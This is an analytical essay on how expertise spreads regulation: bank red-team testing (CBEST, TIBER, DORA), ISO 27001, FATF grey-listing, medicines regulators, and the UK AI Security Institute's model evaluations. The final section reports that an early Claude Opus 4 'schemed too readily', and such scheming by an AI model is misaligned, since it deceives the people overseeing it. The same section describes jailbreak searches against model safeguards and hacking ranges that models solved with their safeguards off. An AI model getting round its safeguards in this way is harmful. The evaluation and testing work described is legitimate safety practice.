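The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), heard about CBEST in an international working group on cyber resilience and consulted the Bank of England early on. According to *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, by two DNB officials, Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019), the Netherlands' financial authorities approved a programme called Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER) in February 2016. A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker.

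The Dutch changed several things. CBEST is part of supervision, but DNB made its tests voluntary and kept the team that ran them apart from its supervisors. Officials worried that a bank would not agree to a daring test if the findings might bring immediate penalties. Supervisors received a summary and could read the details on the bank's premises. DNB didn't require testers to be accredited, because the Dutch market for them was still young.

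A pilot round in 2017, in which DNB had its own systems attacked, led to further changes. The TIBER team began supplying a general description of the threats to Dutch finance, so that each bank no longer had to pay for its own. DNB also added a "Scenario X", in which testers may try techniques that experts expect but nobody has seen yet.

These changes are good evidence that the Dutch adopted CBEST for its substance. They discussed it with the people who had run it, tried it on themselves and dropped the parts that didn't suit them. The third version of DNB's *TIBER-NL Guide* (2020) includes a notice that it contains Bank of England material that DNB has modified.

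### From a voluntary scheme to EU law

By 2018 several European countries wanted schemes of their own, and a bank operating in five of them could have faced five sets of test attacks on its live systems. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks therefore published a common version, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. National authorities could adapt parts of it but had to keep a mandatory core, so that authorities in one country could accept a test done in another. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018) acknowledges CBEST in a footnote. By 2022 authorities in 13 countries had implemented TIBER, according to DNB and Deutsche Bundesbank's *TIBER-EU* (2022).

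A common scheme partly serves to coordinate authorities, because each benefits from using the one its neighbours use. Requiring banks to take part is more burdensome. In 2018 the European Commission asked the three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, whether the EU should have a single testing framework. The agencies replied that it would have benefits but that it was "premature" to pursue a specific framework, because some firms, particularly insurers, were much less prepared than others (European Supervisory Authorities, 2019). They suggested starting with voluntary tests and asked for a clear legal basis.

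In December 2022, the EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risks. Article 26 requires designated firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which mirror the method, process and structure of TIBER-EU, according to its first recital. The rules cover the most important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, clearing houses, and the largest exchanges and insurers, although authorities can exempt a firm when the risk doesn't justify a test (EUR-Lex).

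| | CBEST | Dutch TIBER | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Firms the regulators select, and some that ask | Volunteers among critical institutions | Designated firms, at least every three years |
| **Who oversees it** | Supervisors and cyber specialists | Central bank staff separate from supervisors | A public authority, preferably with staff who aren't supervising the firm at the time |
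| **Who attacks** | Accredited outside companies | Outside companies, no accreditation needed | Testers with a required level of experience, sometimes in-house |
| **Time for the attack** | About 14 weeks, including planning | 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |

The core of CBEST survived all these stages. Specialists still research the attackers a firm actually faces, and testers still imitate them on live systems without warning the defenders. The EU returned to compulsory testing, as in Britain, but kept the Dutch idea that a test is for learning. Testers and defenders have to replay the attack together afterwards, and the firm receives an attestation that the test met the requirements, not a pass or fail.

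The EU replaced accreditation with evidence of experience. An outside testing company needs at least five references, and its team needs a manager with five years of experience. The 2018 version of TIBER-EU recognised only outside testers, but DORA lets many firms use their own staff for two out of every three tests. The largest banks must always hire outside testers.

Britain received less credit over time. DORA cites TIBER-EU and guidance from the G7 as models, according to Hannes Snellman's *Digital operational resilience testing*, and the first recital of the 2025 rules mentions only TIBER-EU. The Bank of England's licence covers its text, so a legislature that describes the same procedure in its own words does not have to acknowledge the Bank. The Dutch still do, most recently in DNB's *ART framework* (2026), a newer guide to such tests.

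### The method or the City of London?

CBEST does well on two of the three conditions in the test for expertise, those on large powers and the freedom to refuse. A 2017 survey by the EU's banking agency found that only a few national authorities organised penetration tests or gave guidance on them, so the Bank of England wasn't writing down what Brussels had already decided. The Dutch could also have ignored CBEST without consequence.

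Market size is harder to rule out as an explanation, because London is one of the world's largest financial centres. Dutch banks with business there might have wanted a similar scheme at home so that the Bank of England would accept its results. Hielkema and Kleijmeer instead cite more sophisticated attacks, what DNB learned abroad, and requests from Dutch institutions that depended on each other's security, though officials may leave out less flattering motives. But the Dutch dropped the accreditation that British regulators insist on, which would have been an odd choice if they had mainly wanted recognition in London.

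London's size as a financial centre probably mattered earlier. It gave the Bank of England important banks to test, enough business to support specialist testers, and a place in the working group where the Dutch heard about the scheme. A central bank in a country with few large banks could have had the same idea but would have found it much harder to try out or publicise. London therefore helped to create the expertise and get it noticed, but the Dutch seem to have adopted the method on its merits.

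EU banks, by contrast, now have a legal duty to comply, backed by the EU's authority over its own market. The Bank of England has no part in enforcing it.

### BS 7799 and ISO/IEC 27001

Another British security standard spread through international standards bodies. In the early 1990s the Department of Trade and Industry worked with large British companies to write down good practice for protecting information. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, published the result in 1995 as BS 7799. A second part, added in 1998, set out requirements that an outside auditor could check.

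ISO and IEC adopted the code of practice in 2000 through a fast-track procedure, in which national members vote on a finished text instead of drafting one together. Several large countries, including the United States and Germany, voted against it. The auditable part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, and international committees have revised it twice since.

Under the standard, an organisation identifies the risks to its information, chooses controls, assigns responsibility for them and keeps checking that they work. An auditor certifies this management system. Certification doesn't require anyone to try to break in, so it is much cheaper than a CBEST test but gives less evidence of how the organisation would fare in an attack. It also suits almost any organisation, from a hospital to a software company.

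ISO's annual survey counted about 97,000 valid certificates at the end of 2024, up from about 71,500 in 2022. The totals depend on which certification bodies report, so the growth is approximate. China held more than a third of the 2022 total, far more than Britain.

BS 7799 is stronger evidence than CBEST that regulatory influence can come from expertise. BSI could not grant or deny anyone access to a market, some of the largest powers opposed the text, and organisations were free to ignore it. Its influence could still plausibly have come from being first instead, since no other international standard of this kind was available in 2000. Once customers began asking suppliers for the certificate, each new holder made it more useful to the next customer. That helps to explain why organisations kept using the standard, whether or not they thought it was the best possible one.

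ISO's voting rules also helped. Each country has one vote, so the United States could not block the text alone, despite its much larger economy.

### Why national organisation matters

The success of BS 7799 fits Büthe and Mattli's theory that countries gain influence in international standard-setting through early information and a single voice. BSI can provide both for Britain. They regard standard-setting as a political contest conducted in technical language, and they think a country does well when its institutions complement the international ones.

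Their surveys of manufacturers, described earlier, suggested that European firms fared better than American ones. Their comparison with finance, summarised in The Regulatory Review, is more telling. It draws on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews, and includes the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose rules for company accounts apply in more than a hundred countries. In accounting the positions are reversed, as American institutions are well organised, European ones are not, and American interests tend to prevail.

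If general economic power decided whose standards prevailed, the same side should have won in both accounting and product standards. Market size could explain the accounting result, because American stock markets were much larger than European ones. It less easily explains why American manufacturers did worse than European ones in product standards.

The theory treats Europe mostly as a bloc, so it doesn't predict whether Britain gains more than Germany or Sweden. Good organisation also doesn't guarantee success. Bjørkholt (2025), in *The Politics of International Standardization*, finds that political, economic and strategic factors influence ISO's work, and she recounts a British defeat over shipping containers. In the 1960s, after a dispute over patents, an ISO committee chose an American design over a British one for the metal corner fittings by which cranes lift containers. The committee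 then realised that it had specified the fitting's shape but not the loads it had to bear. Owners had to weld new fittings onto thousands of containers, at a cost of millions of dollars.

### What Britain lost by leaving the EU

Brexit allows a rough test of how much regulatory influence expertise brings without market access. British officials kept their knowledge of finance when the UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, but they lost their votes and their seats in the EU's supervisory agencies. At the end of that year, British firms lost their automatic right to serve customers across the EU.

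In a 2020 book on five areas of reform after the financial crisis, the political scientists Scott James and Lucia Quaglia concluded that Britain had more success influencing international standards than EU ones. They attributed this to its market power, its regulatory capacity and its alliances, especially with the United States. Within the EU, Britain met more resistance and often resorted to legal challenges or exemptions. In 2013, for example, it failed to stop a cap on bankers' bonuses.

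After Brexit, British firms' access to the EU market depended largely on equivalence, a decision by the European Commission that another country's rules achieve the same results as the EU's. Equivalence lets that country's firms provide certain services in the EU, and the Commission can withdraw it. At the end of 2020, British rules were nearly identical to the EU's because Britain had copied EU law into its own. If equivalence depended only on the quality of a country's rules, Britain should have obtained it easily.

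The Commission granted Britain two temporary equivalence decisions. One, on the institutions that record who owns securities, expired in June 2021. The other covers clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in case one of them defaults. The United States, Japan and Canada hold equivalence in many more areas. The Commission wanted to know how Britain planned to change its rules, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, complained in 2021 that it asked this of no other country. The question was reasonable, since the British government had said it wanted the freedom to diverge, and rules that were identical to the EU's might not stay that way. In January 2021 Amsterdam overtook London as Europe's largest centre for share trading, because EU firms now had to trade many shares inside the EU.

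The decision on clearing houses has lasted because the EU needed it. London clears most of the world's euro interest rate swaps, contracts that firms use to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, and European banks could not move that business quickly. The Commission has extended the decision twice, now until June 2028. In a 2021 article, Manolis Kalaitzake, who studies the politics of finance, attributed such concessions to the two sides' financial interdependence. Expertise helped London build its clearing business, but Britain's advantage here comes from the EU's reliance on that business, much as its old advantage in civil aviation came from airliners having to refuel on its territory.

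The EU is trying to reduce its dependence on British clearing houses. In 2015, while still a member, Britain won a case against the ECB, which wanted clearing houses that handled large amounts of euro business to be inside the eurozone. A law that took effect in December 2024 requires many EU firms to keep an active account at a clearing house in the EU. British regulators understood clearing as well as they had in 2015, but Britain had left the EU and had no vote on the law.

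The same limit applies to technical standards. BSI remained a member of the main European standards organisations after Brexit, so British engineers still take part in their committees. But a 2022 EU regulation lets only the national standards bodies of countries in the European single market decide on standards that the Commission requests, which often support EU law.

Brexit can't show exactly how much market access contributed to Britain's regulatory influence, because Britain gave up its EU votes at the same time. Britain also gave up some influence by choice. James and Quaglia argue that pressure from politicians and regulators was pivotal in its decision to seek a more distant relationship with the EU.

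The method that began with CBEST did not need British votes to enter EU law. The EU adopted DORA nearly three years after Britain left, and by then the Dutch central bank and the ECB had had their own versions of the method for years. British regulators can still run a joint test with foreign ones, but only EU authorities decide whether it counts under DORA.

In June 2026 Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, used TIBER-EU as the baseline for comparing similar schemes elsewhere, to help decide whether testers who had worked under those schemes had enough experience for EU tests. *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026) finds that CBEST and a Canadian scheme match TIBER-EU most closely, ahead of those in Hong Kong and Singapore, where regulators lead the tests less directly. Experience with CBEST may therefore help British testers win work in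 the EU, where qualified testers are scarce, but authorities there still have to assess each company case by case.

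## Verdicts that others rely on

Reliance is when one authority, buyer or insurer acts on another body's verdict instead of making its own. For example, an EU authority would be relying on the Bank of England if it accepted a testing company because the Bank had accredited it. Reliance can give influence to a body that has no power over the party it judges.

In the 1760s, London's marine insurers began paying for a printed register that graded the hulls and equipment of merchant ships. The surveyors couldn't fine a shipowner or keep a rotten ship in port, but an insurer who saw a bad grade could charge more or refuse to insure the ship, which gave the owner a reason to repair it. A rule that is expensive to follow needs a penalty, and here the insurers imposed it, relying on the surveyors' knowledge of which ships deserved it.

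### How the grey list works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries, and it now has about 40 members. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow its standards. The standards aren't legally binding, and FATF can't fine anyone.

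FATF runs mutual evaluations. Experts from other governments and international organisations compare a country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, then visit to see how well the system works. The country can dispute the draft report before FATF's members discuss and publish it. The country gets one of four ratings on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. A country with too many failing ratings becomes eligible for listing, but it gets time to improve first.

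Countries on FATF's grey list have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates, according to FATF (2026). In June 2026 the list had 22 jurisdictions, including Kenya, Kuwait and Monaco (FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026)). In October FATF removed Monaco and three others and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform, Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters. FATF also has a blacklist of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and it asks other countries to take measures against them.

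FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks for countries on its grey list, but other authorities tell firms to take the list into account. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to include it in their risk assessments. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crimes office told banks to consider FATF's position when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

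Banks have a strong reason to heed these verdicts, because their own regulators punish them for careless screening. Standard Chartered, a British bank, paid $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions breaches. A bank also can't easily assess a whole country's risk itself, so a published list saves it effort and gives it something to show the regulator.

### Does the money leave?

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimated how much capital countries lose when FATF lists them. It used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had listed. A country with weak financial controls may lose investors for reasons other than listing, so Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest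 rates. They used a statistical method called lasso to pick the variables that best predicted capital flows and those that best predicted listing, then controlled for both sets in an ordinary regression.

Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country that produces $10 billion in a quarter, that is $760 million less. During the 2007–09 financial crisis, only about a quarter of emerging economies had a larger quarterly fall.

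The estimate is probably too high. Only about 0.7% of the observations came from periods around a listing, and the controls can't capture everything that makes a country both risky and likely to be listed. The result also depends on the length of the period used around the listing. Kida and Paetzold used three quarters on either side, and with one quarter the fall was 4.8%.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to measure what a formal FATF listing adds, since banks may already pull back during the long evaluation. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A comparison of flows just before and just after publication gave a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40% to 70% of the loss came back when FATF removed a country from the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships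 they have closed.

Not all researchers have found an effect. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that listing reduced foreign bank lending by about 15%, but missing data left her with only ten listed countries. When two other researchers included all 47, the estimate shrank to 2% or 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also tried a newer method and found no clear effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. But their estimate for bank lending was very imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so it doesn't rule out the modest losses that Lagarda and Verastegui found.

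The two researchers also interviewed specialists who help banks screen customers. Banks consult many official lists, and they can learn far more about a particular client from commercial databases than from FATF's verdict on the client's country. The researchers concluded that governments comply largely because they believe being listed will hurt them. If so, a verdict can influence those it judges as long as they expect others to act on it.

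### Changing the law

The evidence that governments respond is stronger. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them about six years later. Five years after FATF began its current system of lists in 2010, almost all listed countries had such a law, compared with about 25% of the others. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one.

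Comparing listed and unlisted countries isn't entirely fair, because FATF lists the countries with the weakest rules and makes reform the way off the list. But listed countries overtook some that had started with stronger rules and were under less pressure. Germany and Brazil, which FATF never listed, were much slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries. Listed countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, which suggests that fear of losing it was part of the reason. Their banks often lobbied for stricter regulation of themselves. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad joined the banks, because listing had made their business more expensive.

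A new law doesn't necessarily reduce crime. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) found that FATF had never shown that complying with its standards helps achieve their aims. Federici argues in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* that evaluators still treat a country's political and institutional problems as background rather than as causes of failure. FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to results. The older evidence shows that FATF has leverage over legislation, but is much less informative about whether its expertise is good.

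### How much of this is the large economies?

According to Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), this kind of market pressure requires that the judging body be credible and that the countries it judges be competing for capital. Expertise helps make the body credible, but most of the capital, and the regulators whose fines banks fear, are in the large economies that belong to FATF.

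The list is not simply an American instrument. Greece and the Philippines, both American allies, have been on it, and Morse described in her UCLA Burkle Center talk how FATF threatened to suspend Turkey, one of its own members. FATF gives priority to reviewing its members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF 2024). These criteria depend on a country's importance to the financial system, not its relations with Washington. Even so, the list probably spares the United States some of the burden of acting alone, which would be a good reason for Washington to keep supporting it.

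The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss non-profit, has expertise but lacks FATF's backing from large economies. It publishes its own index of countries' money-laundering risk, taking much of the data from FATF's evaluations. Banks can use the index, but no finance ministry has to agree a reform plan with the institute. FATF therefore fails the test for expertise, since its founders had the largest markets and wanted the rules. Its evaluators' skill makes its verdicts usable, but countries have reason to fear them because of the large economies behind FATF.

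### Two small medicines regulators

Some of the most respected medicines regulators are in small countries. Checking a new drug takes specialists in chemistry, statistics and clinical medicine, and many governments can't afford enough of them. Those governments often rely on foreign regulators, so they need to know which ones to trust.

For years, international buyers used a category called "stringent regulatory authority". A regulator qualified mainly by having taken part, before late 2015, in an international body where regulators and drug companies agree on technical requirements. Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, qualified, but Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) did not because it joined only in 2017.

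In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a replacement, the WHO-Listed Authority, based on assessed performance. WHO confirms that a regulator is eligible and then evaluates its performance in practice, according to Health Policy Watch's *Swiss, Singapore and Korean Regulatory Agencies*. An advisory group of experts makes a recommendation. HSA reached the top level of WHO's maturity scale in January 2022 and joined the list on 26 October 2023 (HSA (2023)). Swissmedic followed four days later, for all regulatory functions (Swissmedic (2023)).

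WHO lists a regulator only for particular products and functions, such as inspecting factories or overseeing clinical trials, and the listing comes up for renewal. HSA's listing, for example, did not at first cover market surveillance, according to BioSpectrum Asia. A health ministry can therefore see which parts of a regulator's work it can safely use.

IFPMA (2023), the drug industry's international federation, says that other regulators, procurement agencies, and the WHO programme that vets medicines for international buyers can rely on a listed authority. A Swiss decision can therefore affect many more patients than Switzerland has. In July 2025 Swissmedic approved a Novartis malaria treatment for newborns and very small infants. Regulators from eight African countries had taken part in the assessment, and Novartis expected them to approve the drug quickly.

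It is much harder to show that companies have changed their conduct. Novartis is Swiss, and it sought Swissmedic's approval because that suited its plans. Drug companies design their trials to satisfy American and European regulators, whose approval opens the largest markets, and then send much the same evidence to Swissmedic and Singapore's HSA. HSA offers a shorter review for drugs that larger regulators have already approved.

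Swissmedic, Singapore's HSA and South Korea's regulator were the first three authorities on the WHO list, but within months WHO added 33 more, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European network, according to the World Patients Alliance. By August 2025 the list covered 39 agencies, according to PAHO's *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities* (2025). If Singapore demanded an expensive extra trial, a company could therefore usually skip Singapore and show other countries the FDA approval it needed anyway.

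Small regulators probably have the most leverage over drugs for diseases that are rare in rich countries, because a company may have little reason to apply to the FDA. Even for these drugs, a company can instead use the EU medicines agency's procedure for medicines meant for use outside the EU.

### When a verdict carries leverage

FATF and the medicines regulators suggest four conditions under which reliance turns a verdict into leverage:

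1. The verdict is public, or at least shared with people who could act on it.
2. Those people have a reason to act on it.
3. No easier judge is available.
4. The judge can say no, and users believe that it would.

FATF comes close to meeting all four, though banks have less reason to act on its verdicts because they have access to better information. The Basel Committee publishes its grades for bank rules, and some are unfavourable, but lenders had little reason to avoid European banks because of a poor grade. Swissmedic and HSA can refuse a drug, and other authorities have good reason to use their work, but a company can usually have its drug assessed elsewhere. The London surveyors had a similar problem. Shipowners who objected to new grading rules at the end of the eighteenth century set up their own register.

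Suppose one surveyor is the best at predicting which ships will sink, but shipowners let her aboard only if she keeps every result confidential. She finds a cracked hull that would cost 5 to repair. The owner expects to lose 3 if he leaves it alone, since the insurer and the crew would bear the rest of the damage. An insurer who knew about the crack would charge him 4 more, bringing his cost to 7, so he would repair the hull if she could publish. Because her results are confidential, he sails without repairing it.

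Her skill is still useful to him. If he has underestimated his own losses and she shows him that they are really 6, he will repair the hull without any pressure. But she is only giving advice, which he takes when it suits him, so she has no leverage, however skilled she is.

Publication isn't enough if one of the other conditions fails. If the government covers insurers' losses, insurers have no reason to charge the owner more, and he again compares 3 with 5. If insurers also accept a certificate from a lax surveyor who charges 1, he pays that. And if the excellent surveyor has to pass every ship, insurers learn nothing from her certificates, so a cracked ship costs no more to insure than a sound one.

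The terms of confidentiality also matter, as they do for people who test AI models. If owners could choose to publish their own results, those with sound ships would do so, and insurers would become suspicious of the rest. A ban on publishing any result removes that signal, because owners of sound ships can't publish either. The surveyor could regain some leverage if she were allowed to tell one other person, such as a harbour master who can keep ships in port, though how much would depend on his willingness to use that power.

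## What AI evaluators can do and what they have changed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can inspect an AI model only if its owner agrees, much as a surveyor can inspect a ship only with the shipowner's consent. AISI's evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Most of the models come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI, and most of those labs are American.

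The British government founded the institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The paper stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit.

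In 2025 AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. According to CEPA, some early recruits came from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, which helped build trust with the companies. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year. Most of its work concerns hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and whether people can keep control of AI systems. It has also run experiments on political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

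AISI staff also advise ministers. In September 2026, Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### Washington, Singapore and Brussels

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced during the Bletchley summit. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. In July 2026 they jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking, according to AISI. Since June the US government has had a classified process for testing models, CEPA reports.

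Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, is smaller and has focused on problems that matter in its region. In 2025 an international network of institutes tested the safety of AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps. Britain led the part on hacking, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. Singapore had already invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in several models. Its government launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit for companies, in 2022.

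Multilingual testing is a sensible specialism for a small country like Singapore. American labs test mainly in English, so a team that can show how a safeguard fails in Malay or Tamil can give them useful information. But the results are mostly about methods, and it is hard to find a lab that has publicly credited one of Singapore's tests with changing a product.

Unlike AISI, the European Commission's AI Office has legal power over the makers of general-purpose models. It enforces the EU's AI Act, can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. AISI has more experience of testing, but the AI Office has the influence that comes with the EU's large market.

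### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI's hardest published hacking test is Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network that an agent tries to break into). It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weak path for the model to find, and its defences followed many practices that security specialists recommend.

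Evaluators design a test around a specific way a model could cause harm. If the worry is that a criminal could use a model to take over a company's network, the test has to resemble that attack closely enough for success to be evidence of the risk. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes the usual method. Engineers wrap the model in software called a scaffold, which gives it tools, instructions and help with recovering from errors. They typically hide a "flag", such as a piece of protected data, in the target system, so a computer can score the attempt by checking whether the model found it.

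The evaluators also try to get the model's best performance, since an attacker would. For Zero Energy, AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could make them do.

Between 10 and 13 November 2026, before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI tested an early version of it. It solved the range in all 12 runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). The agents ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The newer model was also faster and cheaper:

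| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs solved** | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| **Median time to solve** | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| **Median cost** | $429 | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so twelve successes don't show that the model always succeeds. But the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to a defender when an attempt costs less than $200.

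AISI compares results like these with those of earlier models and of people, either experts or novices depending on the threat. Human baselines are hard to set because people's performance depends on how long they get, whether they may use the internet and whether they have a reason to try. For some risks, AISI instead compares people who have an AI model with people who have only a search engine. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. One of them, tested in 2025, was the first to complete cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

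The lab gets the results and may act on them. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with a "Critical" rating for cyber capability, which it had assigned using its own threshold. AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, and said they supported the rating.

### Flaws that labs repaired

The best evidence that AISI has changed what labs do comes from its tests of safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. AISI's testers search for jailbreaks, inputs that get around these safeguards. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Beaumont mentions dozens of flaws in tests with OpenAI and Anthropic.

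OpenAI would have tested its safeguards without AISI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes intensive automated attacks by its own staff on GPT-6 Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Labs also use other outside testers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that criminals could use the model to do real damage, though not against fully hardened targets. In 2025, OpenAI fixed two flaws in an agent within a business day of CAISI reporting them.

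So some of the flaws that AISI reported would have come to light anyway. But AISI tests models shortly before release, when a lab has presumably repaired the flaws its own staff found, so whatever AISI still finds is something they missed. AISI also has knowledge that the labs lack. CEPA points to its access to national security information, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. I give the dozen repairs more weight because they came from testing a model that OpenAI thought was nearly ready, rather than one that had not yet been tested.

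The repairs also cost OpenAI little, since retraining a filter is cheap compared with a launch. No company wants its chatbot to help someone make a biological weapon. Like the biologists who told a fishing country that it was damaging its own stock, AISI changed what the lab did by reporting a problem the lab already wanted to fix. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what a lab would do if a repair were expensive.

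Safeguards in general have improved. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way around the protections of every system they tested. AISI probably deserves part of the credit for the improvement, but the labs were also investing heavily in safeguards, and nobody has separated the two effects.

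### Inspect

AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which it released in 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them (such as a single question or an agent with tools) and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect runs the tests on the evaluator's chosen model and records every step so that others can check or repeat the work. AISI has since added tools for isolating agents from the rest of a computer system and for reading long records of their actions.

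Governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, according to Beaumont. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, add that AI safety non-profits have adopted them. For example, METR, a research organisation in California that tests how well AI agents work on their own, had built its own platform, Vivaria, but decided to move to Inspect.

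METR's choice of Inspect is better evidence of influence through expertise than Brunei's choice of a sandbox, because METR's engineers knew the problem well, had a working alternative and would have to use the new software every day. Without Inspect, most evaluators would have used their own tools or one of several other free ones, and comparing results would have been harder. Inspect comes close to passing the test for expertise, since Britain has a small market, no large power had asked for the software and anyone could refuse it.

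Like TCP/IP, Inspect spread partly because it worked, was free and arrived early. It also spread a coordination rule, since evaluators benefit from sharing a format and a lab can run its tests in Inspect without giving up anything. The software has influenced how people test models, which is different from influencing what labs do about the results.

### Institutes and system cards

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say Britain often helped set them up. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have founded institutes since the international network began in 2024.

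The United States can't have copied a British success, because the two governments announced their institutes within days of each other. After ChatGPT made AI a political subject, several other governments would probably have wanted a team that understood frontier models even without Britain's example. Britain more likely influenced when they set up these teams and the form they took, as technical bodies that test models and don't regulate. Setting up such a body commits a government to very little. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA he was sceptical that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

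Mentions in system cards are the weakest evidence of AISI's influence. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a new model to describe how it was tested, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards have often mentioned AISI's work. The labs would have published the cards without AISI, and naming a government tester gives them credibility. A mention shows that the lab thought the test worth reporting, but it shows influence only if the card also describes something the lab changed as a result.

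### Has a finding stopped a release?

There appears to be no documented case of an AISI finding delaying or stopping a model's release. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. CEPA reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week. By then, Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model.

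In 2025, Apollo Research, a London company that tests whether models deceive people, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed too readily. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar behaviour in the early version, and the company did not say that the advice had delayed the launch.

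AISI has never claimed a veto. It wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. It also can't compel a lab to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the access it depends on has been under threat.

### Tests that stop being hard

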